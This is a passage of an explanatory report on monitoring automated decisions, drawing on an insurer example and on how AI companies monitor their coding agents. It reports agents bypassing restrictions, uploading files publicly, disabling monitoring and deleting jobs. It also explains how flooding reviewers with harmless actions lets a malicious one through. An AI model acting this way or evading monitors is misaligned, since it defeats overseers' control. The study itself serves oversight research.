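The control chart detects a large, sudden change slightly faster than the CUSUM does, so quality engineers often run both. Lowering the CUSUM limit from 5 to 4 would cut the time to detect a one-standard-deviation change from about ten weeks to eight, but false alarms would come every 168 weeks on average instead of every 465.

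If a CUSUM gives one false alarm in nine years, an insurer that ran a separate one for each of 50 claim types would get a false alarm about every nine weeks.

These averages also assume that the insurer knows exactly what normal looks like, but a short spring trial gives only a rough idea. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested whether a CUSUM could detect when a medical model's errors became more unequal between groups of simulated patients. At their reference setting, it missed eight real changes and gave 27 false alarms. These mistakes depended much more on the random draw of simulated patients than on the disease the model was predicting. The team concluded that a limit tuned on one set of patients doesn't carry over to another.

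The amount of normal variation can change too. A weekly percentage varies more in a quiet week, with few borderline claims, than in a busy one. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) recommends adjusting the alarm limits to the conditions so that the risk of a false alarm stays constant.

Neither method shows whether the baseline was good. If the model was already swapping dates in spring, the chart's baseline would include those errors. If somebody recalculates the baseline every month from the latest figures, a sufficiently slow drift will never set off the alarm.

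### Drift without harm and harm without drift

Many alarms monitor input drift instead of checking decisions directly, because the right answers often arrive late or never. These alarms are useful only to the extent that input drift goes along with worse decisions, and either can happen without the other.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital system took between 2016 and 2020. A model checked the X-rays for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. When COVID-19 arrived, a drift alarm based on the images and the model's outputs went off after some delay, but the model's average accuracy score hardly changed.

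This doesn't mean that the model was safe to use on the new patients. COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings, so the score did not measure whether the model missed it. In addition, software extracted the "correct" answers from radiologists' reports, and the pandemic could have changed how radiologists wrote them.

Some changes were also hard to see in averages. When the team altered the mix of patients from two hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3%, while the scores for individual findings were more likely to change.

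The alarm detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only once it reached 30%, and Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. It also needed many images. With 500 images, it never detected an increase in male patients, but with 4,000 it did once the increase reached 40%. A small clinic could take months to produce 4,000 X-rays, while the insurer receives that many claims in two or three days.

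Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, separated drift from harm more directly. They altered the numbers that two chest X-ray models compute internally, in ways that mathematically could not affect the models' answers. An alarm that monitored these internal numbers went off in all six tests, while one that monitored the outputs did not go off in any. When the team blurred, brightened or otherwise altered the images themselves, the internal alarm went off in 97% of tests and the output alarm in 52%. In 22 of the 60 tests, the models' stated probabilities matched the true outcomes more closely than before.

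The opposite also happened when the team directly shifted the outputs of two other models. The output alarm caught all four of the larger shifts, which made the models' probabilities less accurate, but the alarm on the internal numbers missed them.

The changes were artificial, and the first two models had missed the team's quality threshold, so the percentages would not apply to a hospital. The tests do show that an alarm can correctly detect drift without indicating whether the drift causes harm.

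Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organization, had an alarm of this kind in ordinary use for a model that helps it decide which chronically ill patients nurses should follow up first. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that in mid-2023 Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in the results of one blood test. Someone still had to find out that the model gave that test little weight. According to the paper, the shift could have affected the model's scores if the test had mattered more.

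An input alarm can also fail to go off while decisions get worse, because the right answer may change even if the cases stay the same. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists this as *concept drift*. Suppose the insurer stops covering bicycles stolen from unlocked sheds. The claims look the same as last month's, but the model keeps approving payment for these bicycles.

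Input alarms are most useful for deciding when to look more closely. Kore and colleagues suggest using them to trigger a proper accuracy check, and to keep the sample for such checks up to date. Suppose that 0.2% of car claims and 3.2% of home claims are faulty, and that 90% of claims are for cars. Overall prevalence is

*0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 3.2% = 0.5%*

After a storm, 90% of claims are for homes, and prevalence rises to 2.9%. If the adjusters keep rereading 180 car claims and 20 home claims a week, the split set in spring, they will still estimate prevalence at 0.5%. An input alarm would give them a reason to change the split.

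### When more review finds less

So far, the catch rate has stayed at 40% however many claims the adjusters read. In practice, a larger quota leaves less time for each file. As an illustration, suppose the catch rate falls with the number of reviews a day according to

*d(n) = d<sub>0</sub> · e<sup>−n/c</sup>*

where *d<sub>0</sub>* is the catch rate with almost no workload and *c* sets how quickly it falls. The number of faults found in a day is then *n · p · d<sub>0</sub> · e<sup>−n/c</sup>*. Its slope is proportional to *1 − n/c*, so it rises until *n = c* and falls after that. With *d<sub>0</sub>* = 60% and *c* = 100, one adjuster working five days a week would get these results:

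| Claims reread per day | Catch rate | Faults found per week |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 100 | 22% | 0.55 |
| 200 | 8% | 0.41 |
| 300 | 3% | 0.22 |

Rereading 200 claims a day would find about as many faults as rereading 40, for five times the work. This result depends on how the catch rate falls as the number of reviews grows, which nobody has measured. If the rate fell more gently, for example as *d<sub>0</sub> ÷ (1 + n/c)*, each extra review would add fewer faults to the total but never reduce it.

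A larger quota can reduce the total number of faults found only if the adjuster reads every file less carefully, perhaps by hurrying from the start. If the adjuster read the first 40 files as well as before and only then got tired, reading more files could not lower the total.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires while approving a coding agent's actions. A monitor gives each action a risk score and escalates those above a threshold. Turan collected 125 actions, deliberately including many hard ones, and judged that 83 of them needed a person's approval or should be blocked. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review, down to a minimum of 20%.

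| Reviews before reliability falls | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse in each case, because harmless actions used up the reviewer's careful reviews before some of the dangerous actions arrived. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the monitor escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When the monitor escalated 26%, the attack failed until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions.

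Turan states that the result follows from the assumed decline and is not a finding about real people. No human reviewer took part, and all the results come from the same 125 actions. Real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh. The best share to escalate would differ in another workplace, so the insurer can't assume that 64% is right for its own reviewers.

Overloaded oversight is a concern whatever the exact numbers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that becomes saturated faster than people can intervene as one way that systems of several AI agents can fail. The insurer's better monitor would add 239 flags a week to the 200 random reviews, more than doubling the workload. If the same adjuster had to do both, the 40% catch rate would probably fall.

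### Where the formulas break down

Meletis and colleagues point out that the simplest calculations assume that the test is perfect and that every animal is equally likely to be infected and equally likely to be tested, and that these assumptions usually don't hold. The insurer's formula allows for an imperfect reviewer, but it still assumes that faults are independent, the right answer is known and the catch rate is constant.

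Faults often cluster. Cattle catch infections from others on the same farm, and a repair shop's date format affects all of its bills. Clustering does little harm if the adjusters pick claims at random from the whole week. But if they reread only Monday's first 200 claims, and all 50 faults come from a batch of bills that arrived on Thursday, they will find none of them.

The formula also assumes that a careful reviewer can establish the right answer. Vets follow up a positive result with further tests until they confirm it or rule it out, but there may be no such test for a borderline claim. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles. It labeled 45 of them safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic one. Two human adjusters with different attitudes to risk could disagree just as much, and the measured prevalence of faults would then depend on who reviewed the claims.

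Sometimes the organization is measuring the wrong thing. Bajaj cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five checks while the variety of its outputs fell to less than a sixth of its earlier level. More accuracy checks would not have revealed that decline. Bajaj also distinguishes failures that an organization could detect by adding a measurement from failures that no available signal would show. A swapped date is the first kind, because the original bill shows the right one. If the insurer had thrown the bill away, the error would be the second kind, and rereading the file would not reveal it.

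The assumption that the catch rate is constant may be the most dangerous one. An average of 40% could mean that adjusters have a 40% chance of recognizing any given fault, or that they always recognize 40% of the *kinds* of fault and never the rest. Catch rates differed widely between kinds in both the luggage searches and the programming experiment, so the truth is probably somewhere between these two cases.

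In the first case, 1,500 reviews give the insurer a 95% chance of finding a fault. In the second, if all 50 weekly faults are of one kind, the chance can't exceed 40%, even if the adjusters reread every claim. Both cases would produce the same average catch rate, but in the second, if the faults are all swapped dates and the adjusters can't recognize them, every week's review will find no faults.

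## Records of automated monitors in use

A monitor can read every claim and still miss faults, and few organizations publish figures on how well their monitors perform in daily use. Most of these figures come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which use AI agents for much of their programming and research and have other AI models review those agents' work. They are the only two companies known to have published such information, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI policy research center GovAI.

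### From the transcript to the reader

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes the chain that the company used in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that its staff relied on heavily for programming:

1. An agent works on a task, and software saves a transcript.
2. A monitor, at that time the model Claude Opus 4.6, reads the transcript or parts of it and flags anything suspicious.
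3. A second stage discards common kinds of false alarm.
4. Another AI tool summarizes what remains and picks out the most worrying actions.
5. Researchers read about 50 transcripts a week and escalate those that need a response.

Anthropic ran two monitors in parallel. One read only what the agent wrote. The other also read the agent's instructions and the material it was working on, but in the most common tools it checked only a quarter of the agent's actions, plus anything the first monitor had flagged. If that quarter is chosen at random, the second monitor has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75<sup>10</sup>) of checking at least one action in a transcript of ten.

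Both monitors could read the agent's *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning that current models write out as they work. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls this the most informative signal monitors have. Watching only an agent's actions gives a minimum of oversight, which works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating.

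If the insurer's model pays a claim that is under fraud review, the payment alone shows the breach. If it pays a borderline claim, its reasoning might show that it did so to clear the queue. But the reasoning behind a fraud referral with a swapped date would look sound. Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor, as it did when Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic's chain is *offline monitoring*, which reviews actions the agent has already taken. A *blocking* monitor checks an action before the agent takes it and can refuse it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), points out that blocking monitors generally stop a single action while the agent keeps working, and that stricter blocking would probably slow the work. Anthropic relies on offline monitoring mainly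 for harm that its staff can reverse, or that is small compared with the value of finding out about it.

During one of UK AISI's tests of hacking skills, agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest tests and began monitoring tests in real time before resuming most of the paused ones.

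The insurer could divide its own cases in a similar way. It can remedy a wrongful fraud referral with an apology and compensation, but it will struggle to recover money it has already paid out. It therefore has more reason to check payments beforehand than referrals.

### Fifty cases a week

In March 2026, OpenAI said its monitor, based on GPT-5.4 Thinking, covered 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. Most of the remaining 0.1% came from unusual or local setups. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reports what the monitor had found in its first five months. Pistillo and colleagues collected Anthropic's more recent figures.

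| | OpenAI, to March 2026 | Anthropic, later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity covered | 99.9% of internal coding traffic | The most-used internal platform |
| Transcripts | Tens of millions in five months | An estimated 50 to 100 million a week |
| Flags | About 1,000 moderate alerts, none at the highest level | About 100,000 a week |
| Cases that go to people | The alerts, or about 46 a week | About 50 a week |

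The estimate for Anthropic comes from its statement that the monitor flags one or two transcripts per thousand. It implies that safety staff read roughly one in every one to two million transcripts. At OpenAI, the share was between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

Employees still look at some of the rest, since they often check the results of the tasks they gave the agents. Anthropic says that its staff don't blindly trust the model, partly because they know the mistakes it usually makes. But no company has counted these checks, and people tend to check less once a system becomes routine.

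The two flag counts are not comparable, because Anthropic's includes everything its monitor flags, while OpenAI's includes only alerts above a certain severity. The last row of the table shows that two companies with very different volumes both sent about 50 cases a week to people. That may be a coincidence, but a company can also adjust its filters until the number of cases matches what its staff can read. The number would then indicate very little about how often the agents misbehave.

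Many of OpenAI's 1,000 alerts came from its own staff deliberately testing the system. Among the real cases, OpenAI found agents that were too eager to get past restrictions to finish a task, including some that tried to upload files to the public internet. It saw no evidence that the agents had aims beyond the task. Similarly, the agents that Lee and colleagues tested on office work most often gave the user's goal as their reason for breaking a rule.

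OpenAI reserves its highest alert level for rare and serious misbehavior, such as an agent that consistently schemes against the company. No alert has reached this level, which is encouraging, but how much so depends on the monitor's catch rate. A monitor that catches 90% of such cases would have only a 1% chance of missing both if there were two, while one that catches 10% would have a 12% chance of missing all of them even if there were 20. Nobody can measure the catch rate on real cases, because OpenAI has not found any.

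### What the filters remove

Claude Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on Anthropic's computers. The first monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached the researchers. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the second stage of monitoring focuses on a few very dangerous kinds of behavior. The company would have liked to see both incidents, since the deletions clearly went against what the users wanted.

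An ordinary business would worry about an agent that deletes other people's work by mistake. The monitor had flagged this problem, but the filter discarded the flag because Anthropic had designed it to look for something worse. This second stage discarded 95% of the flags from the monitor that read the fuller record, so its design matters at least as much as the monitor's. Anthropic's staff also changed the filters regularly without measuring how many real problems each change would filter out.

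The chain found several cases of dishonesty by the model that staff had not otherwise detected, along with several of its most dangerous actions. Anthropic's researchers also spent tens of hours reading transcripts from the model's training and testing. They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts at random or by other methods that did not depend on an AI system's scores, and they found few important problems that the monitors had missed. This evidence is useful, although it comes from a different set of monitors.

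When the chain passes a case on, staff still have to decide whether to investigate it. Anthropic says they are less likely to pursue rare failures that could not plausibly lead to a major incident, and that an investigation may not reliably catch subtle misbehavior when the evidence is ambiguous. Giving rare failures less attention is a sensible use of scarce time, but a slow change in an AI system's priorities would produce this kind of ambiguous evidence.

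The people who do the final review may also rely on the AI tools that supply their information. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which participants worked with AI agents that developers had secretly assigned to favor a particular option. Participants chose that option 86% of the time. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have chosen it anyway, but a researcher who reads an AI-written summary before the transcript is in a similar position to these participants.

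Neither company has published a thorough test of its human reviewers, such as one with deliberately planted errors. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

### How long a flag waits

A correct flag has no effect until someone acts on it. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into three parts: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to the remedy.

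OpenAI has disclosed one incident in enough detail to show how long each stage of the response took. The monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later. Stopping the agent took another two and a half hours. The first two stages made up about a tenth of the total delay, so a faster monitor would have made little difference. A person reviewing a flag may have to work out whether it is a false alarm, whose task the agent is doing and what else will break if it stops.

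Anthropic's reviews almost always happen within a week of the agent's work, and within a few days when a model is new. A week is quick enough to learn how a model tends to behave, but much too slow to prevent harm from a particular action.

A sudden rise in flags would lengthen the wait. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that an incident with 5,000 flags could take nearly two years to clear at 50 a week. They accept that reviewers could speed up in an emergency. Anthropic's staff do read 50 a week, but they may be able to read far more.

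Companies face constant pressure to involve people less. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time, and it has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. Every check a company removes makes the work noticeably faster, but the harm from removing it may never become visible.

### Two criticisms from outside

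OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately, and others they had missed. GovAI objects that this proves little if employees notice only obvious misbehavior. Suppose that agents misbehave 100 times, 20 of them obviously. Employees report those 20, and the monitor flags those and eight of the other 80. It has matched every employee report but caught only 28% of the misbehavior.

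A researcher who works on OpenAI's monitoring answered a similar objection online. They argued that a model would first have to come up with a way to avoid detection, and that the monitor would probably notice the planning because the reasoning of current models is easy to monitor. They added that tougher tests of the monitor were a high priority. This is a reasonable answer for deliberate evasion, but it doesn't address plain mistakes, such as misreading a date, which involve no planning for the monitor to notice.

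GovAI's complaint about Anthropic concerns the later stages. Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag staged misbehavior, but not how often those cases get through the filters and reach a person. The difference could be large. If a monitor flagged 90% of faulty cases, the filters kept 80% of those and reviewers recognized 70% of what they read, the catch rate of the whole chain would be

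*0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 50%*

Anthropic's April report describes a simple test of the filters, but the test used only five planted transcripts, too few to establish a rate.

GovAI wants companies to publish four figures: the share of the agents' output that they monitor, the share of staged cases that reach a person, the share of those that the person escalates, and the time from action to detection. It adds that these figures are meaningful only if the staged cases resemble real ones.

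METR, the outside evaluator for which Anthropic had been gathering transcripts in August, considered Anthropic's monitoring when it reviewed the company's August 2026 risk report. The report claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from Anthropic's models' misbehavior was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

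The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light, as they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, but it redacted nothing, and they made only minor changes in response to its comments. Anthropic has since announced that it will give evaluators more access, which would answer part of the criticism. It had conceded in April that its errors in monitoring and other areas reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models."

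Outside evaluators depend on the companies' cooperation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, any of which could have withdrawn without the public learning of it. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Outsiders' reports may therefore be somewhat more favorable to the companies than the evidence warrants.

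### Why monitoring may become harder

For their May 2026 report, Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and identified more than 20 ways in which oversight of AI systems could get worse. According to UK AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, current methods largely work well on today's systems but depend on features that could disappear, above all the habit of reasoning in readable text. Some developers may switch to designs in which a model reasons entirely in its internal numbers. The experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant, and about whether monitoring actions, together with safeguards such as blocking or reversing suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm.

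By December, the institute had tested new models before their release to track the properties that make models possible to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in a test of its behavior. This may not have changed how the model behaved. But the more often models suspect a test, the more important monitors become and the harder they are to evaluate, because companies rely on staged cases to evaluate them.

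This matters more for limits and priorities than for the insurer's simplest errors. A model might refer every borderline claim to an adjuster during a test but pay such claims without referral in the December rush. A model that confuses the day and the month will do so whether or not it detects that it is being tested.

The institute also warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties involved. A monitor's catch rate could fall for months, and the only visible sign might be fewer flags, which could look like an improvement.

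Adding AI systems to check one another is not a reliable remedy. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues investigated why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. Appointing one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification.

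Experiments by Le and Kunz showed that people respond to unclear responsibility in much the same way. Srinivasan and colleagues studied agents doing a job together, so their results may not apply to a chain of monitors and filters. Still, a company that builds such a chain should test whether each stage checks less carefully when its instructions mention a later stage.

### What an ordinary firm could copy

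OpenAI and Anthropic built the models they monitor and can read everything those models write. METR received the models' raw reasoning only because the companies agreed to provide it for an assessment. A firm that rents a model may get much less, perhaps only the final answer and a short explanation. The insurer should find out what its supplier will let it see before designing a monitor that relies on the model's reasoning.

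The insurer's small size is an advantage, though. If its monitor flagged one or two claims per thousand, as Anthropic's does with transcripts, the claims manager would get only 10 to 20 flags a week. One person could read them all, without a filter that might discard an accidental deletion. But even if every flag were correct, the monitor would catch at most 20 of the 50 faulty claims. To catch more, the insurer would need a more sensitive monitor.

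The insurer would also need a monitor that looks for different things. The two companies mainly want to know whether an agent is working against them, while most of the insurer's trouble comes from plain mistakes. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes among what monitoring should detect, and some are easy to define. A program that compares the repair date on the original bill with the date in the model's note would find more swapped dates than a monitor given a general instruction to look for suspicious behavior.

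The insurer also needs to know that its monitor is running. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, were not running on contractors' conversations for eleven months. If the insurer planted a known fault among each week's claims, it would discover such a gap within days. By recording when the monitor flagged each fault and when somebody dealt with it, the insurer would also get small-scale versions of the figures that GovAI wants from the AI companies.

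The hardest thing to copy may be the speed of the human response, which began three minutes after the flag. OpenAI has dedicated staff to respond to alerts, while the claims manager has a department to run. If the manager reviews flags on Mondays with the weekly summary, a payment flagged on a Tuesday will wait six days. By then the money will have gone, unless the insurer holds every flagged payment until somebody reviews it. But most flags will probably be false, so most of the customers kept waiting will have valid claims.

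## Trials of ways to keep human reviewers looking

When a monitor holds a payment, a person must still review it and may approve it after a glance. Airports, psychologists and interface designers have developed several ways to keep reviewers attentive. Some are decades old, but hardly anyone has tested them on people who check a current AI system month after month.

### Fictitious weapons in real luggage

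Airports plant fake threats on a very large scale through *threat image projection*, which adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. Screeners get feedback whether they report the weapon or miss it.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains why airports plant images of weapons in the X-rays that screeners check. Real weapons are so rare that screeners tend to miss them (the low-prevalence effect) and almost never learn how well they are doing. Planted images make targets more common and let airports measure each screener's catch rate. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

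Screeners at the European airport in the study caught 88% of the planted images. They might do worse with real weapons, because some of the planted images looked unrealistic, and a screener who learns to spot bad picture editing will score well without getting better at finding weapons. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34% showed either a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag.

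The 88% also doesn't show that planting images improves detection. To find out, researchers would have to compare these screeners with others who never see planted images.

The insurer could copy an old claim, swap the day and month in the model's note, and put the file among the 200 that adjusters reread each week. Those 200 contain about one real fault. Ten planted ones would raise the prevalence from 0.5% to about 5%, which might itself make the adjusters more alert. If their true catch rate is 40%, the number of planted claims needed to estimate it to within ten percentage points is

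*1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 92*

That would take about nine weeks for one kind of fault and more than six months for three kinds. The insurer would also have to make sure it never paid a planted claim.

The closest thing to a trial with current AI is the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Participants fixed more silent faults after learning which ones they had missed, but everyone got this feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

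### Keeping the test honest

Programs that plant errors also need maintenance. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, examined how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ran threat image projection at American airports. The TSA had turned the feature off on some new X-ray machines for an extended period because the software was incompatible. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports submitted no results, and TSA headquarters had no regular process for catching this.

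The TSA also uses the results to update its images. It may replace an image of a weapon that nearly everyone spots, and it reviews images that people often miss in case they are unrealistically hard. This is reasonable, but a similar policy could mislead the insurer. If no adjuster found a swapped date, somebody might decide that swapped dates were unfair and stop planting them. The measured catch rate would then rise, even though adjusters were still missing swapped dates in real claims.

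Under a related requirement, clinical laboratories in the United States must process test samples, whose correct results only the tester knows, alongside samples from real patients, or face sanctions. Pistillo and colleagues cite this as a precedent for testing AI oversight, but they don't report how many laboratory errors it reveals. Even with the correct results hidden, technicians who can tell which sample is the test may take more care with it than with a patient's sample.

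Pistillo and colleagues accept this objection in a footnote, saying that such tests probably overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work. The TSA found evidence of this problem in its covert tests, in which people try to carry prohibited items through a checkpoint. In 2015, a contractor repeated the local staff's tests at 40 airports, and the screeners did worse. The TSA concluded that its earlier scores had probably been too high, partly because airports had struggled to keep the tests secret. The results are classified, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference was.

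A 2019 GAO report describes how the TSA changed its tests of airport screeners. Local tests now take place at varying times, and the testers must come from outside the airport. A separate inspection team tells the airport's security director about its tests only just before they begin. The team tests several checkpoints at once and leaves after one round, because word spreads quickly among screeners.

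The objection is weaker when an organization plants errors all year than when it announces a test week, which would mostly measure how people read during that week. An adjuster who knows that any file could be a test has a reason to read every file properly, which is what the insurer wants. The measured catch rate would then describe ordinary work, as long as the planting continued and the adjusters couldn't tell planted claims from real ones. The insurer could check whether they can by occasionally asking them to guess which claims were planted.

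Weaknesses found by covert tests can remain unfixed, however. At a 2019 U.S. House hearing, a member quoted GAO's finding that covert tests had identified nine security vulnerabilities since 2015. By September 2018, the TSA had formally resolved none of them.

### Testing monitors and people together

Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to plant flaws throughout their agents' work, for example, a code change that secretly lets an intruder in. Each company would report the share of flaws that neither its monitors nor its staff caught. Because the flaws could appear anywhere, the test would also expose places where no monitor was running, such as the contractor conversations that Anthropic's classifiers missed for eleven months.

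Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has already done part of this by planting failures in real records of agents' work to test automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Neither company has publicly extended the test to human reviewers, and doing so would take up some of the reviewers' time. If Anthropic planted 20 flaws a week and half of them got through the filters, those ten would make up about a fifth of the roughly 50 cases its staff read. A company could plant fewer flaws, but it would then have to wait longer for a reliable figure.

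Planted errors also reveal what several monitors all miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, which suggests that adding a monitor of a different make can help. But the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

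If this pattern holds elsewhere, the insurer should plant claims with a missing document as well as claims with a wrong date. However, Litvak didn't count false alarms, so we don't know how many sound passages the systems flagged. Using several monitors together would also combine their false alarms.

### Breaking a check on purpose

Measuring a catch rate takes dozens of planted claims, but one deliberate fault may be enough to show whether a check works at all. Wu used this method to discover the 67 checks that were not running.

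The insurer could create a £1 million payment to a dummy account and see whether its monitor flags it. It could then disconnect the monitor from the claims system and see whether anyone notices. Each test takes a few minutes, and a failure is clear evidence of a problem. A pass is much weaker evidence that the monitoring works, because a monitor that catches a £1 million payment may still miss one that is £400 too high. The main risk is that the test causes harm, so the dummy account must be unable to pay out.

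The case for this practice rests on incidents like Wu's, because no trial has compared organizations that use it with those that don't. The practice matters more when an AI system can interfere with its own monitoring. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's agents had launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

### Giving the work back for a while

Another approach is to return the automated task to people at intervals. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, participants watched automated engine gauges while doing two manual tasks over three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group had to do the gauge task themselves for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly had to. The automation stayed on throughout for everyone else.

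Participants in every group caught few of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. The two groups that could get the task back caught significantly more after the manual period. The experiment ended less than an hour later, so it can't show whether the benefit would last until the next day.

Nobody appears to have repeated the gauge experiment with people who check a language model's work. The Polish colonoscopy study gives a reason for caution: its doctors' unaided detection rate fell even though they worked without the software on some days. But that study measured the doctors' own skill at finding growths, while the gauge experiment measured how well people supervised a machine.

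At twenty minutes a claim, the insurer's adjusters would spend about 33 hours a week sorting 100 claims by hand. Those claims would include only one model error every two weeks, so this is a slow way to find errors. The insurer would gain more if sorting by hand made adjusters better at checking the other 9,900 claims, or taught new staff how to judge a claim. Nobody has measured either benefit in a workplace.

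### Deciding before seeing the answer

The insurer's home adjusters see the model's recommendation as soon as they open a file. They could instead record their own decision before seeing it. Designs that interrupt quick acceptance in this way are called *cognitive forcing functions*.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) reports an online test of three ways to keep people checking an AI system's suggestions, with results from 199 participants. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with something similar in flavor. A simulated AI system made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong because it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrate.

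In one forcing design, people decided first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In a second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and others had no AI help. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

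| | Correct, all meals | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 42% | 49% | Not applicable |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing made people less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but on meals where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people with no AI help. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

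Overall accuracy hardly changed either. Judging from the averages, forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the suggestion was right. This drop may be due to chance, but even a small loss matters if the AI system is usually right. Suppose the insurer's adjusters reviewed all 10,000 claims this way. If they corrected an extra 19% of the 50 faulty decisions, they would fix about ten more, but spoiling just 1% of the 9,950 good decisions would add about 100 errors.

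When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. On average, though, they rated the designs that forced them to think only slightly lower than the simpler ones (3.62 against 3.78 out of five), a difference that could easily be chance. People who enjoy hard thinking showed the clearest dislike of the forcing designs, although they benefited from them more consistently than others did.

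Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that the recommendations introduced.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) used tasks closer to current office work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan before giving a final judgment, a second considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

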